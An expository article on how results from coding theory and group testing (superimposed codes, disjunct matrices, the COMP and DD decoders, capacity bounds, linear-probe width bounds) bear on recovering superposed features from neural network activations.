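# Coding theory and feature superposition in neural networks: what capacity and decoding results predict about recovering features

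## Features, codes and decoders: the background

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Interpretability research, the study of what trained networks compute, treats this vector as a mixture of features. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as whether a text is in French or whether a picture contains a dog's snout. Layers appear to hold far more features than they have dimensions by adding together overlapping directions, one for each feature. This is called superposition, and it makes features hard to recover because measuring one also picks up traces of the others.

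Coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably, has studied the same kind of mixing since the 1960s. Several users transmit on a shared line, and the receiver gets the sum of their signals and has to work out who was transmitting. The theory gives precise results on how many signals can share the line and what the receiver must do to separate them. How far those results apply to neural networks depends on how closely the two problems match.

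### Features as directions

Write n for the number of features, d for the width of the layer (the length of the activation vector) and k for the number of features active on one input. The standard model gives each feature i a fixed direction wᵢ in d-dimensional space and, on each input, a value xᵢ that is usually zero. The activation vector h is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its value:

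h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ = Wx.

The d-by-n matrix W, whose columns are the directions, is the dictionary. The set of features with nonzero values is the support.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) motivate the model with word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty were directions. The features may be complicated functions of the input, but the model assumes that h depends linearly on their values. This assumption has exceptions in real networks. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point to quantities that language models represent along curves and to concepts that spread over several dimensions.

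Suppose the columns have unit length. The obvious way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ, which gives

wᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

This sum is called interference. It is zero when all the directions are at right angles to each other, but at most d directions can be, so some must overlap when n > d. The coherence of the dictionary measures the worst overlap between any two directions. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns.

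Sparsity, meaning that k is much smaller than n, makes such a mixture decipherable. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which red, green and blue lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Three features then share two dimensions, so different colours can land on the same point. For example, a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) both give the vector (1/3, 0). If at most two of the three primaries are allowed at a time, each point belongs to only one colour, but this excludes salmon and white, which use all three.

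Superposition is different from polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. For example, if two features lie at right angles in a plane, each aligned with one neuron, rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The features still don't interfere with each other, and rotating them back recovers both completely.

### The toy model and the sparse autoencoder

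Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to find out whether training produces superposition at all. They generated synthetic vectors x in which each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into d numbers by h = Wx and then tries to rebuild it with the same matrix transposed:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the bias b is a vector of learned offsets. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error between x and x̂, with more weight on features marked as more important. As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU.

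One set of runs used 20 features and 5 dimensions. The linear control kept only the five most important features, no matter how sparse the data was. The ReLU network did the same while the features were dense. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, first in antipodal pairs (two features pointing in exactly opposite directions) and later in other arrangements. A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

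The ReLU matters because it removes some interference. When a single feature is active, any feature whose direction has a negative inner product with it gets a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive interference, though it shrinks the true readings too. Both effects weaken as more features are active at once, since their interference adds up. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their findings that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the formula has since been studied more as a mathematical object than used as a simulation. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, for example, prove theorems about exactly this readout.

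In the toy model, the experimenter chose x and can check x̂ against it, but in a trained language model, researchers have only samples of h and must estimate both x and W. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network with two steps. The first computes a long list of nonnegative numbers z from h using a linear map, a bias and, in the basic version, a ReLU. The second rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions weighted by z. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt h, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps most entries of z at zero. Ideally, the learned directions approximate the columns of W, and z approximates x.

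The first step of an SAE is called the "encoder", but in coding theory it would be a decoder, because it estimates feature values from the activation vector. An SAE is scored on how accurately it reconstructs h, which it can do well even with the wrong dictionary.

### Messages, codebooks and receivers

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) described the basic problem of communication as reproducing a message at another point, "either exactly or approximately". A code assigns each possible message a codeword, which is the string of numbers the sender transmits, and the codebook is the full list of codewords. The channel is whatever happens to the codeword on the way, typically the addition of random noise. The rate of a code is the number of bits of message per number sent, and the capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which longer codewords can make the chance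 of error arbitrarily small. When an approximate copy is enough, its quality is measured by distortion, the average squared error between the original and its reconstruction, which can be reduced by using more bits. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats networks as reproducing features approximately in this sense, and uses SAE activations to estimate how many interference-free channels a layer's features would need.

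Nearly every part of a superposition code has a counterpart in the feature model. In the codes described in *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* (Barron and Joseph, 2010), the sender encodes a message by choosing a small subset of a list of random vectors, then transmits the sum of the chosen vectors.

| Communication | Neural network |
|---|---|
| message | the support: which features are active |
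| codeword | the activation vector, a sum of active columns of W |
| codebook | all sums of the permitted sets of columns |
| channel noise | the part of h that the dictionary does not account for |
| receiver | a later layer, or an SAE |
| rate | bits needed to name the support, divided by d |

Barron and Joseph's setting differs from a trained network in several ways. They draw their columns at random, fix the nonzero values in advance, treat all messages as equally likely, and give the receiver the dictionary. In a trained network, the columns come from training, the values vary, and some features tend to occur together. An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. If no receiver that knows the dictionary can succeed on a given kind of input, an SAE that has to learn it cannot either. A proof that some receiver can succeed is much weaker evidence that an SAE can, because that receiver may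 need random columns or an enormous search.

### Three uses of one name

A search for "superposition" in the coding literature turns up three bodies of work, and only two of them bear directly on features.

The oldest of these codes comes from document retrieval. Kautz and Singleton (1964), in *Nonrandom Binary Superimposed Codes*, considered a file in which each document has 5 to 15 descriptors from a dictionary of thousands. Each descriptor has a binary codeword, and the document's entry is the digit-by-digit OR of its descriptors' codewords, so it has a 1 wherever any of them has a 1. The descriptors must be recoverable from the entry. This is h = Wx with OR in place of addition. Ericson and Györfi (1988), in *Superimposed Codes in R^n*, replaced OR with ordinary sums of unit vectors. They required any two sums of at most k vectors to be a minimum distance apart, so that small disturbances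 cannot turn one into the other. A set of vectors with that property is a feature dictionary for features that are either on or off.

In *Broadcast Channels* (Cover, 1972), superposition is a way for one sender to reach several receivers whose channels differ in quality. Cover arranges the codewords in clouds. A receiver on a poor channel can identify only the cloud, which carries a coarse message, while a receiver on a good channel can also identify the point within the cloud and so gets a finer message as well. Unlike feature superposition, this scheme doesn't involve selecting a few items from a huge dictionary, so the theory puts no limit on the number of features in a layer. Several later layers may read one activation vector, which is a little like broadcasting, but they all receive the same vector, and the gain in Cover's scheme comes from channels of unequal quality.

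The third is Barron and Joseph's sparse superposition codes. Barron and Joseph credit Cover with the idea of sending a sum of codewords, but they use the sum to reach a single receiver. *Sparse Regression Codes* (Venkataramanan, Tatikonda and Barron, 2019) describes the same codes under their newer name and also uses them to build broadcast schemes of Cover's type, which makes the names harder to keep apart. Interpretability researchers have begun to borrow the vocabulary too. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), for example, cites work by Adler and colleagues that recasts superposition as "feature channel coding".

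### Two features on one axis

Shi and colleagues solve the smallest case of superposition exactly, with two independent features sharing a single dimension. Each feature is on (value 1) with probability p and otherwise off (value 0). The features have directions +1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. This equals 1 if only the first is on, −1 if only the second is on, and 0 if neither or both are.

Read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are right unless both features are on, in which case h is 0 and both come out as off. That happens with probability p², so the mean squared error of each reading is p². The yardstick is R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance; a score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always answering with the average. The variance is p(1 − p), so

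R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 this is 0.89, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.99.

A linear readout, any rule of the form ah + c, does far worse. Its best R² is the squared correlation between x₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is exactly 1/2 for every p. Making the features rarer doesn't improve the score because the mean squared error and the variance of x₁ shrink in proportion. The best line is p + h/2. When only the second feature is on, this line gives p − 1/2 for the first feature, whose true value is 0. A low score from a linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is missing.

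No decoder can distinguish "both features on" from "neither on", because both give h = 0. The best possible decoder outputs a compromise between the two cases at that point, which at p = 0.1 raises R² only from 0.889 to 0.890. Sharing the axis still gives a total squared error of 2p², compared with p for storing one feature cleanly and reading the other as always off, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. If the dropped feature is read as its average rather than zero, sharing is better only when p is below 1/3.

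### Three choices behind every bound

Whether one dimension suffices for two features depends on the distribution of the inputs, the class of decoders and the error criterion. The ReLU readout is perfect if the two features never occur together, but it fails if an adversary picks the inputs, since the adversary will switch both on. With linear decoders only, R² stays at one half. At p = 0.01, the ReLU readout gets the support right on 99.99% of inputs, although its R² is 0.99.

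The same choices explain most of the apparent conflicts between published bounds. One of these choices is whether the inputs are random or arbitrary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the toy model's readout with on/off features and require exact recovery of the support. For well-spread dictionaries, they prove that recovery succeeds with high probability on random inputs when k, the number of active features, is below the order of d/log n. This is typical recovery. Worst-case recovery must succeed on every input with at most k active features, and k can then only be of order √d. A rough calculation explains the gap. Two columns of a well-spread dictionary overlap by about 1/√d. On a random input, the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel, so k of them add up to about √(k/d), which stays small until k approaches d. In the worst case, the overlaps all have the same sign and add up to about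 k/√d, which is already large when k reaches √d.

Group testing, the problem of finding k infected samples among n by testing pooled samples, has a similar pair of results. *On the Optimality of the Kautz-Singleton Construction in Probabilistic Group Testing* (2018) analyses a design from the 1964 work. The number of tests grows with k² if the design must identify every possible set of k infected samples. If a small chance of failure is acceptable, changing one parameter of the design reduces this growth to k log n.

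How many features a linear readout can recover also depends on the error criterion, which is easier to overlook. For n uncorrelated features of equal variance in d dimensions, no linear readout can explain more than a fraction d/n of the variance on average. This follows from an error bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues, and gives the 1/2 in the two-feature case. The same survey reports a theorem by Garg and colleagues that one linear map can read a number of features exponential in d, each to within a fixed tolerance, provided few are active at once. The two results are compatible because an error within the tolerance can still be large relative to the variance of a rare feature. For example, a feature that is 1 for one input in 50,000 and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.00002. A readout that is always off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, which is 500 times the variance, so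 its R² is far below zero, but a cut-off at 0.5 would still tell on from off every time.

The best-known gap between decoders is in the width they need. A single linear map needs a width that grows roughly as k², while methods that solve an optimisation problem for each input need one that grows roughly as k.

### A million features, twenty active

Results stated in such different terms are easier to compare using one set of numbers. Let n = 1,000,000 be the number of features and k = 20 the number active on each input. These are round figures and don't describe any particular network. If every set of 20 features is equally likely, each feature is active on one input in 50,000. There are about 2³³⁸ possible supports (sets of active features), so identifying one takes about 338 bits. In a layer of width 4,096, this is about 0.08 bits per dimension.

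Storing these features only as antipodal pairs would take 500,000 dimensions, and no layer is that wide. The pairs would be very reliable, since both members of some pair would be active on only about one input in 5,000. By contrast, 338 dimensions would be enough if each carried one bit of the message and the decoder could search through every possible set of active features. How close a layer can get to 338 depends mostly on how much computation its decoder is allowed.

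## Superimposed codes and group testing

Group testing is the decoding problem with OR in place of addition. It began in the 1940s, when the United States was screening large numbers of conscripts for syphilis and nearly every test came back negative. As Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026) describe in *Group Testing*, Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 to mix the blood of a group of men and test the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group, and a positive result means that at least one man is infected.

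Dorfman then tested each member of the positive groups separately. With n people of whom k are infected, the best group size is √(n/k), and the procedure takes at most 2√(nk) tests. For a million people and 20 infections, the groups have about 224 people each and the procedure takes at most 8,944 tests. Repeated halving takes far fewer. It starts with k equal groups, splits any positive group in two, tests one half, and continues with a half that must contain an infection. This takes about k log₂(n/k) tests plus a few for each infection, or somewhat more than 312 in this example.

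Both procedures choose later tests after seeing earlier results. A network layer can't do this, because training sets its weights before any input arrives. The relevant theory is nonadaptive testing, where the experimenter chooses every pool in advance. Each feature corresponds to a person and each neuron to a test. A neuron's pool is the set of features that switch it on, so the neuron is on whenever at least one of them is active. Column i of the dictionary W has a 1 for each neuron that feature i switches on and a 0 for every other neuron. The activation vector h is the elementwise OR of the active features' columns, and the width d is the number of tests.

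### Disjunct matrices

Under OR, active features cannot cancel each other, but several of them can make another feature look active by switching on all of its neurons. A binary matrix is k-disjunct if no k features can do this. Formally, for any k columns and any other column, some row has a 1 in that other column and a 0 in all k columns.

With a k-disjunct dictionary, we can recover any set of at most k active features without error by declaring a feature active exactly when all of its neurons are on. An active feature always passes this test because it switches on its own neurons. An inactive feature always fails because, by the definition of k-disjunct, it has at least one neuron that none of the active features switches on.

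A better decoder could relax this requirement only slightly, because any dictionary that allows recovery of every support of up to k features must be at least (k − 1)-disjunct. Otherwise, some k − 1 features would together switch on every neuron of another feature. When those k − 1 features are active, the layer looks the same whether or not the other feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

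### 343 features on 49 neurons

Kautz and Singleton's 1964 paper builds disjunct matrices from polynomials. A small case uses the numbers 0 to 6 with arithmetic modulo 7, so that 5 + 4 = 2. Each of the 7³ = 343 polynomials a + bx + cx² stands for a feature. The 49 neurons form seven blocks of seven, one block for each value of x. In block x, the feature with polynomial f switches on neuron f(x). For example, 1 + x² takes the values 1, 2, 5, 3, 3, 5, 2 at x = 0, …, 6, so its feature switches on neuron 1 in the first block, neuron 2 in the next, and so on. Each feature's column in the matrix therefore has 49 entries, seven of them 1s.

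Two features share a neuron wherever their polynomials agree. The difference of two such polynomials has degree at most 2, so it has at most two roots, and the two features share at most two neurons. Three active features can therefore switch on at most six of the seven neurons of any other feature. This makes the matrix 3-disjunct, so the simple rule identifies any three active features.

Four active features can make an inactive one look active. The polynomials x(x − 1), (x − 2)(x − 3), (x − 4)(x − 5) and x − 6 each agree with the zero polynomial at their own roots, and together those roots cover all seven values of x. When the features for these four polynomials are active, the feature for the zero polynomial looks active too.

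There are 6,666,891 sets of three among 343 features, so telling them apart takes at least 23 on/off neurons. The construction uses about twice as many. The gap is wider for a million features with 20 active. In that case, each feature can be assigned a different polynomial of degree under 4 over a field of 61 elements. Two of these polynomials agree in at most three places, so 20 active features cover at most 60 of another feature's 61 neurons. This takes 61² = 3,721 neurons, against a counting bound of 338. A layer of 4,096 ideal on/off neurons would still be wide enough to represent a million features and identify any 20 active ones without error.

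### What worst-case recovery costs

Some of the gap between 338 and 3,721 is unavoidable. Erdős, Frankl and Füredi conjectured in the 1980s that a k-disjunct matrix with more columns than rows has at least (k + 1)² rows. Huang and Liu (2026), in *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*, proved an asymptotic form, and *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (2026) proved the exact statement the same month. For k = 20, the bound is 441 neurons. An arbitrary decoder needs only a (k − 1)-disjunct dictionary, which lowers the bound to k² = 400.

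The theorem also limits superposition. Once (k + 1)² reaches n, a disjunct dictionary needs as many neurons as features, so giving each feature its own neuron is optimal. With a million features, this happens at k = 999.

The bound (k + 1)² doesn't depend on n, but the required width does. D'yachkov and Rykov showed in 1982 that when n is large compared with k, the width must be at least of order k² log n / log k, with a constant that approaches 1/2 for large k. Aldridge and colleagues give a random construction with a width of about e k² ln n, so the two bounds differ by a factor of order log k. The constants are better understood for small k. *Bounds on the rate of superimposed codes* (2014) tabulates upper and lower limits on how fast log₂ n can grow with d. For three active features, each doubling of n requires between 5 and 12 extra neurons, or 3 if rare errors are acceptable.

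### Why rare errors are so much cheaper

Suppose k features are active, and each feature joins each neuron's pool independently with probability 1/k. A neuron rules out a particular inactive feature if its pool contains that feature and no active one, which happens with probability (1/k)(1 − 1/k)ᵏ, or about 1/(ek). The chance that none of d neurons rules the feature out is about e^(−d/(ek)). To avoid all errors, this chance must be much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of possible errors, so d must be about ek ln N.

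Typical recovery concerns one particular support, so there are about n possible errors, one for each inactive feature, and the width needed is ek ln n. In worst-case recovery, the same pools must work for every support, and there are roughly nᵏ⁺¹ combinations of a support and an inactive feature. This makes the logarithm, and therefore the width, k + 1 times larger. In the example, the typical case needs about 750 neurons, while this argument gives about 14,000 for the worst case. At this size, the polynomial construction needs far fewer neurons than random pools, but the k² bound still applies to it.

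Aldridge and colleagues report that a width of order k log n is enough for every support if the decoder may misclassify a small number of features, even when an adversary corrupts some of the test results. Someone interpreting a network can usually tolerate one wrong feature in 20, so the k² scaling required for exact recovery may matter less in practice than the theorems suggest.

### Two fast decoders

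The simple rule from the disjunctness proof has the name COMP, short for combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit. In practice it runs in the opposite order:

1. Find the neurons that are off, and strike out every feature in their pools.
2. Declare all remaining features active.

COMP never misses an active feature, but it wrongly reports an inactive feature as active when all of that feature's neurons happen to be on. Its threshold with random pools is ek ln n, or 751 neurons in the example. At that width, it wrongly reports an average of about one inactive feature in the million on each input. With 1,000 neurons, the average drops to 0.014. One threshold unit per feature could carry out the procedure by checking whether the sum over the feature's neurons reaches its maximum.

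Independent random pools need extra width because a few features end up in too few pools. If every feature joins the same number of randomly selected pools, COMP's threshold falls to k ln n/(ln 2)², which is 575 neurons. Each feature then has about 20 neurons, and about half of all neurons are on for a typical input. The probability that all of an inactive feature's neurons are on is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

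COMP learns nothing from the neurons that are on. Aldridge, Baldassini and Johnson (2013), in *Group testing algorithms*, introduced a decoder called DD, for "definite defectives", that uses them:

1. Strike out features as in COMP, and call the survivors candidates.
2. Look for neurons that are on and have exactly one candidate in their pool. Something must have switched such a neuron on, so its candidate is active.
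3. Declare everything else inactive.

DD never reports a false feature, but it can miss a real one if each of its neurons is shared with at least one other candidate. DD can work with a few false candidates, whereas COMP works only if there are none. DD's threshold therefore has ln(n/k) or ln k, whichever is larger, in place of ln n.

| Decoder | Independent pools | Equal number of pools per feature |
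|---|---|---|
| COMP | 751 | 575 |
| DD | 588 | 450 |
| Any decoder | at least 338 | at least 338 |

The figures for COMP and DD come from limits as n grows, and they underestimate the number of neurons needed at this size. With 588 neurons and independent pools, about 24 false candidates survive the first step, more than the 20 active features, and DD often misses an active feature. With 750 neurons, DD's chance of any error is well below one in a thousand, while COMP still returns about one false feature per input.

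### When the counting bound is within reach

The rate of a group-testing scheme is log₂ C(n,k)/d, where C(n,k) is the number of possible supports. An on/off neuron carries at most one bit, so the rate cannot exceed 1. The chance of success falls quickly beyond this limit, because no decoder succeeds with probability above 2ᵈ/C(n,k). With 318 neurons instead of 338, even the best decoder identifies the correct support for fewer than one input in 700,000.

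Whether nonadaptive testing can reach a rate of 1 depends on sparsity, expressed by the exponent α in k = n^α. Aldridge and colleagues survey results that together settle the noiseless case. The capacity is 1 for α up to 0.409, and above that it is (ln 2)(1 − α)/α, which falls as α grows. With a million features, this threshold is about 280 active features, while 20 active features correspond to α = 0.22. Above the threshold, masking limits the rate. Every neuron that some active feature switches on is also switched on by other active features, so h is the same whether or not that feature is active.

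With ordinary random pools, the decoder that achieves this capacity searches for the smallest set of features that explains which neurons are on and off, a problem that is NP-hard in general. Fast decoders appear to do worse. DD with equal pools reaches ln 2, or about 0.69 bits per neuron, for α up to 1/2. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues showed that algorithms that evaluate low-degree polynomials of the data, a broad class of fast algorithms, cannot beat 0.69 on such pools as α approaches zero. The same group reached capacity in polynomial time by arranging features and neurons in overlapping compartments, so that a decoder can solve the first few compartments and use the answers to solve the next. Aldridge and colleagues know of no one who has tried this design in practice. For on/off neurons and typical inputs, fast decoding with ordinary random pools therefore requires about 1.4 times as many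 neurons, a small increase compared with the one needed to guarantee recovery of every support.

Superposition offers no advantage for exact recovery when a fixed fraction of the n features is active, however small the fraction. Any nonadaptive scheme with fewer than n tests has an error probability that stays above some positive constant, and with 1% fewer tests than features, that probability approaches one as n grows. Testing each feature separately is therefore the optimal nonadaptive scheme. A decoder that may get some features wrong can still save many tests when the active fraction is low.

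### Noise

If each neuron is independently in the wrong state with probability ρ, the capacity is at most 1 − h(ρ), where h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). Some schemes reach this limit when k is a small enough power of n. An error rate of 1% lowers the capacity by 8%, and an error rate of 11% halves it.

Errors harm COMP far more than you would expect from these numbers. In the example with 751 neurons, about 480 are on, and each one misread as off makes COMP rule out at least one active feature. If each reading has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 480 are read correctly is below 1%. The usual fix is to rule out a feature only when several of its neurons are off, with a threshold that depends on the noise level.

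The direction of the errors also matters. If neurons sometimes switch on when they should be off, but never fail to switch on when they should, an off neuron is still reliable. COMP still works, but it has fewer off neurons to use. If 10% of the neurons that should be off are on, the width has to grow by about 11%.

### Replacing OR by addition

An activation vector is a sum, which keeps information that an OR discards. In quantitative group testing, each test returns the number of active items in its pool. A count between 0 and k could carry up to log₂(k + 1) bits, but when the pools are fixed in advance, the counts cluster within about √k of their average, so each carries only about half that many bits. The smallest possible width is about 2k log(n/k)/log k for large n and k. With k = 20, a count carries at most about 3.2 bits, so identifying 20 features out of a million takes at least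 106 neurons. The asymptotic formula gives about 145.

Addition also removes the k² factor from the number of neurons needed for worst-case recovery. If each feature belongs to each pool with probability 1/2, two supports that each contain j features missing from the other produce the same count at a given neuron with probability C(2j,j)/4ʲ, or about 1/√(πj). For j = 20 this is 0.125. There are about 2⁶⁷⁴ pairs of disjoint sets of 20 features, so with 226 neurons the expected number of indistinguishable pairs is below one, even after including pairs of smaller sets. Some choice of pools must therefore give every set of up to 20 features its own activation vector.

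With OR, no decoder can do this with fewer than 400 neurons, and the required number grows at least as k². With addition, it grows roughly as k log n/log k. The sum contains enough information at this smaller width, so a linear probe needs a width of order k² because of the simplicity of the decoder. Decoding with far fewer neurons takes more computation. The counting argument provides no better method than comparing h with every possible support, but Hahn-Klimroth and Müller have found compartmented pools that allow polynomial-time decoding at a width of order k when k is a fixed power of n.

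Exact counts also assume that the decoder can read h with no error. Without noise, even two dimensions would be enough, because almost any choice of a million unit vectors in the plane gives a different sum for every set of 20. But there are so many sums that at least two must lie within 10⁻⁴⁹ of each other. Ericson and Györfi's Euclidean superimposed codes prevent this by requiring a minimum distance δ between the sums of unit vectors.

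A packing argument then limits the number of features. Pick a support of size k at random. The mean squared distance of its sum from the average sum is at most k, so at least half of all the sums lie in a ball of radius √(2k). Balls of radius δ/2 around those sums cannot overlap, and comparing volumes gives

½ C(n,k) ≤ (1 + 2√(2k)/δ)ᵈ.

With n = 1,000,000, k = 20 and δ = 1, the width must be at least 90. For large k and fixed δ, log₂ n per dimension can be at most about (log₂ k)/(2k), so the width must grow at least as fast as 2k log n/log k. The width for exact counts has the same form, so this bound allows a dictionary that resists small disturbances without needing a width that scales with k².

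### How far an activation vector fits

Of these models, the Euclidean code is closest to h = Wx, because it adds real-valued directions and allows for some disturbance. The OR model fits only a layer whose neurons saturate as soon as one feature in their pool is active. The OR model also appears in constructions that compute Boolean circuits on binary codes, where the designer chooses the pools.

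Real features take graded values, which is a serious problem for the additive model because the minimum distance δ assumes that every active feature has the value 1. A feature with the value 0.05 moves h by only 0.05, which noise can hide, and two features at half strength can add up to the same count as one at full strength. The OR model loses less from graded values if each neuron takes the maximum of its inputs. In what Wang, Gabrys and Vardy called tropical group testing, each test returns the strongest level in its pool. A version of COMP assigns each feature the weakest reading among its neurons and recovers all the levels with the same ek ln n tests as before.

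The number of active features also varies between inputs, and decoding errors rise sharply once it passes a threshold. A decoder that is almost perfect on ordinary inputs can therefore fail completely on one with unusually many active features. For example, if 40 features are active in the 750-neuron dictionary built for 20, only 13% of the neurons are off, and about 8,000 inactive features pass COMP's check.

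The guarantees for COMP and DD hold even for features that always appear together, as long as the pools are random, because the analysis fixes one support and averages over the pools. In principle, correlation also reduces the number of neurons needed. Suppose that the million features form 10,000 families of 100, and that each input activates ten members in each of two families. Identifying the support then takes 114 bits instead of 338. COMP does not benefit from this, because it does not use the probabilities of different supports.

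Average-case results for random pools assume that the pools are chosen independently of which features occur together. This assumption can fail in a trained network, because the same data determines both which features occur together and which neurons they share. Training could give features that often occur together separate neurons, which would make decoding easier than with random pools. It could also give related features overlapping sets of neurons, which would make the most common supports the hardest to decode. Neither the average over random pools nor the worst case over all supports describes a dictionary learned this way.

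## Reading each feature with a fixed linear probe

A linear probe estimates one feature by taking the inner product of the activation vector h with a fixed vector. Researchers use probes to test whether a network represents some property. A neuron in the next layer also takes an inner product of h with a fixed vector before applying its nonlinearity. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read every feature.

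The name "linear representation hypothesis" often covers two separate claims. Linear representation means that h = Wx, so each feature adds its own direction to the activation vector. Linear accessibility means that each feature i also has a probe vᵢ for which vᵢ·h is close to xᵢ. Features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible, as when two features have opposite directions on one axis.

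To measure the gap, Garg and colleagues fix a tolerance ε and consider every input with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. Every probe must be right to within ε on every such input:

|vᵢ·Wx − xᵢ| < ε.

The designer may choose both the dictionary and the probes. The smallest width that makes this possible is

- at most of order k² log n / ε², and
- at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) for a fixed ε, provided that ε > √(5k³/n).

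### The upper bound: nearly orthogonal columns

For the upper bound, Garg and colleagues use the directions themselves as probes. If the directions have unit length, each active feature adds interference of at most the coherence μ. The total is at most kμ, so a coherence just below ε/k is enough.

Random columns have low coherence. If each entry of W is set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip, the inner product of two columns is an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the chance that its absolute value exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs of columns, so when d exceeds 4 ln n/μ², the expected number of pairs that exceed μ is less than one, and some choice of signs has no such pairs. Substituting μ = ε/k gives a width of 4k² ln n/ε².

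For a million features with 20 active, this comes to about 88,000 dimensions at ε = 1/2. At ε = 0.1 it comes to 2.2 million, more than the one million needed to give each feature its own dimension.

The polynomial matrices from group testing do much better at this size. Each feature gets a different polynomial of degree under 3 over a field of 101 elements, evaluated at 81 points. The layer has 81 × 101 = 8,181 dimensions. Each feature uses 81 of them and shares at most two with any other feature. After scaling to unit length, 20 active features can change another feature's reading by at most 40/81, or about 0.494. So 8,181 dimensions are enough for ε = 1/2 on every input with up to 20 active features.

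### The lower bound: some probe must fail

The lower bound concerns the n-by-n matrix M = VᵀW, where the columns of V are the probes. Its entry Mᵢⱼ = vᵢ·wⱼ is the response of probe i to feature j. Since Vᵀ has only d columns, M has rank at most d. The tolerance requires every diagonal entry to lie within ε of 1. If d is too small, some row i must contain k off-diagonal entries of the same sign, all larger than ε/k in absolute value. Switching on those k features while feature i is inactive then moves the reading of feature i by more than ε.

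1. **A rank bound.** Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a matrix close to the identity must have high rank. If an N-by-N matrix has ones on the diagonal and all other entries are below μ in absolute value, with μ between 1/√N and 1/2, its rank is at least of order log N/(μ² log(1/μ)). Applied to M with μ of about ε/k, this only shows that a narrow layer has one large off-diagonal entry somewhere.

2. **Many blocks.** Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's bound to every block of M that keeps the rows and columns of r = n/(4k + 1) features. Each block also has rank at most d. If d is below the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k), every block contains a large off-diagonal entry, so any r features include a pair that interferes.

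3. **Turán's theorem.** Draw a graph whose vertices are the features, and join two features if they interfere. No r vertices can be free of edges among themselves. Turán's theorem limits how many edges a graph can have without containing r vertices that are all joined to one another. Applied to the pairs that do *not* interfere, it leaves at least 2kn pairs that do. In the example, r is about 12,346 and there are at least 40 million interfering pairs.

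4. **Two pigeonhole steps.** Each interfering pair gives at least one large entry in M, so the n rows share at least 2kn large entries and some row has 2k of them. At least k of those have the same sign.

The factor 1/log k in the result comes from the log(1/μ) in Alon's bound. The condition on ε comes from the same bound, which requires μ = ε/k to exceed 1/√r.

### Correlated directions, correlated probes

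Interference depends on vᵢ·wⱼ, the overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's direction. A simpler proof, showing that some of n directions in a narrow space must overlap, would therefore cover only the case where each feature's probe is its own direction. In general, the directions may overlap heavily with one another, and so may the probes, without determining vᵢ·wⱼ.

Garg and colleagues prove this with a construction that is easiest to see with two spare dimensions. Given nearly orthogonal unit vectors cᵢ, and unit vectors a and b along the spare dimensions, the feature directions are wᵢ = cᵢ + 3a and the probes are vᵢ = cᵢ + 3b. Any two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, as do any two probes, while a feature's direction and its own probe have a similarity of only 0.1. Yet vᵢ·wⱼ is exactly cᵢ·cⱼ, so the readings are as good as they would be if each cᵢ were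 both direction and probe.

An SAE has one vector for detecting each feature and another for writing it back. The two often differ, which has caused some confusion about which one is the feature's true direction. A feature can have both a direction, which writes it, and a separate probe, which detects it. High similarity between two dictionary columns therefore doesn't show that the features interfere.

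The construction relies on long vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all directions and probes have length close to 1, then as ε shrinks, each probe must line up with its own direction and different features must be nearly orthogonal. Long probes also create a practical problem, because every reading triples any noise along b.

### What the formula gives for real sizes

For a million features with 20 active, the lower-bound formula gives 400 × ln(50,000)/ln(20), or about 1,445 dimensions, when its constant is set to one. The theorem covers tolerances ε above √(5 × 8,000/1,000,000) = 0.2. The 1,445 figure is only a rough guide because nobody has worked out the constant, and the true bound also rises as ε falls.

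*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a million features with 100 active. It gives 20,000 dimensions for linear recovery and 920 for nonlinear methods, and points out that a typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two. For these values, the theorem requires the tolerance ε to exceed √5, or about 2.24. A tolerance above 1 is no constraint, since a probe that always outputs zero satisfies it. The 20,000 figure is therefore an extrapolation beyond the theorem's range. Garg and colleagues call their condition "not very consequential" because they have in mind values of k of order log n, which is about 14 here.

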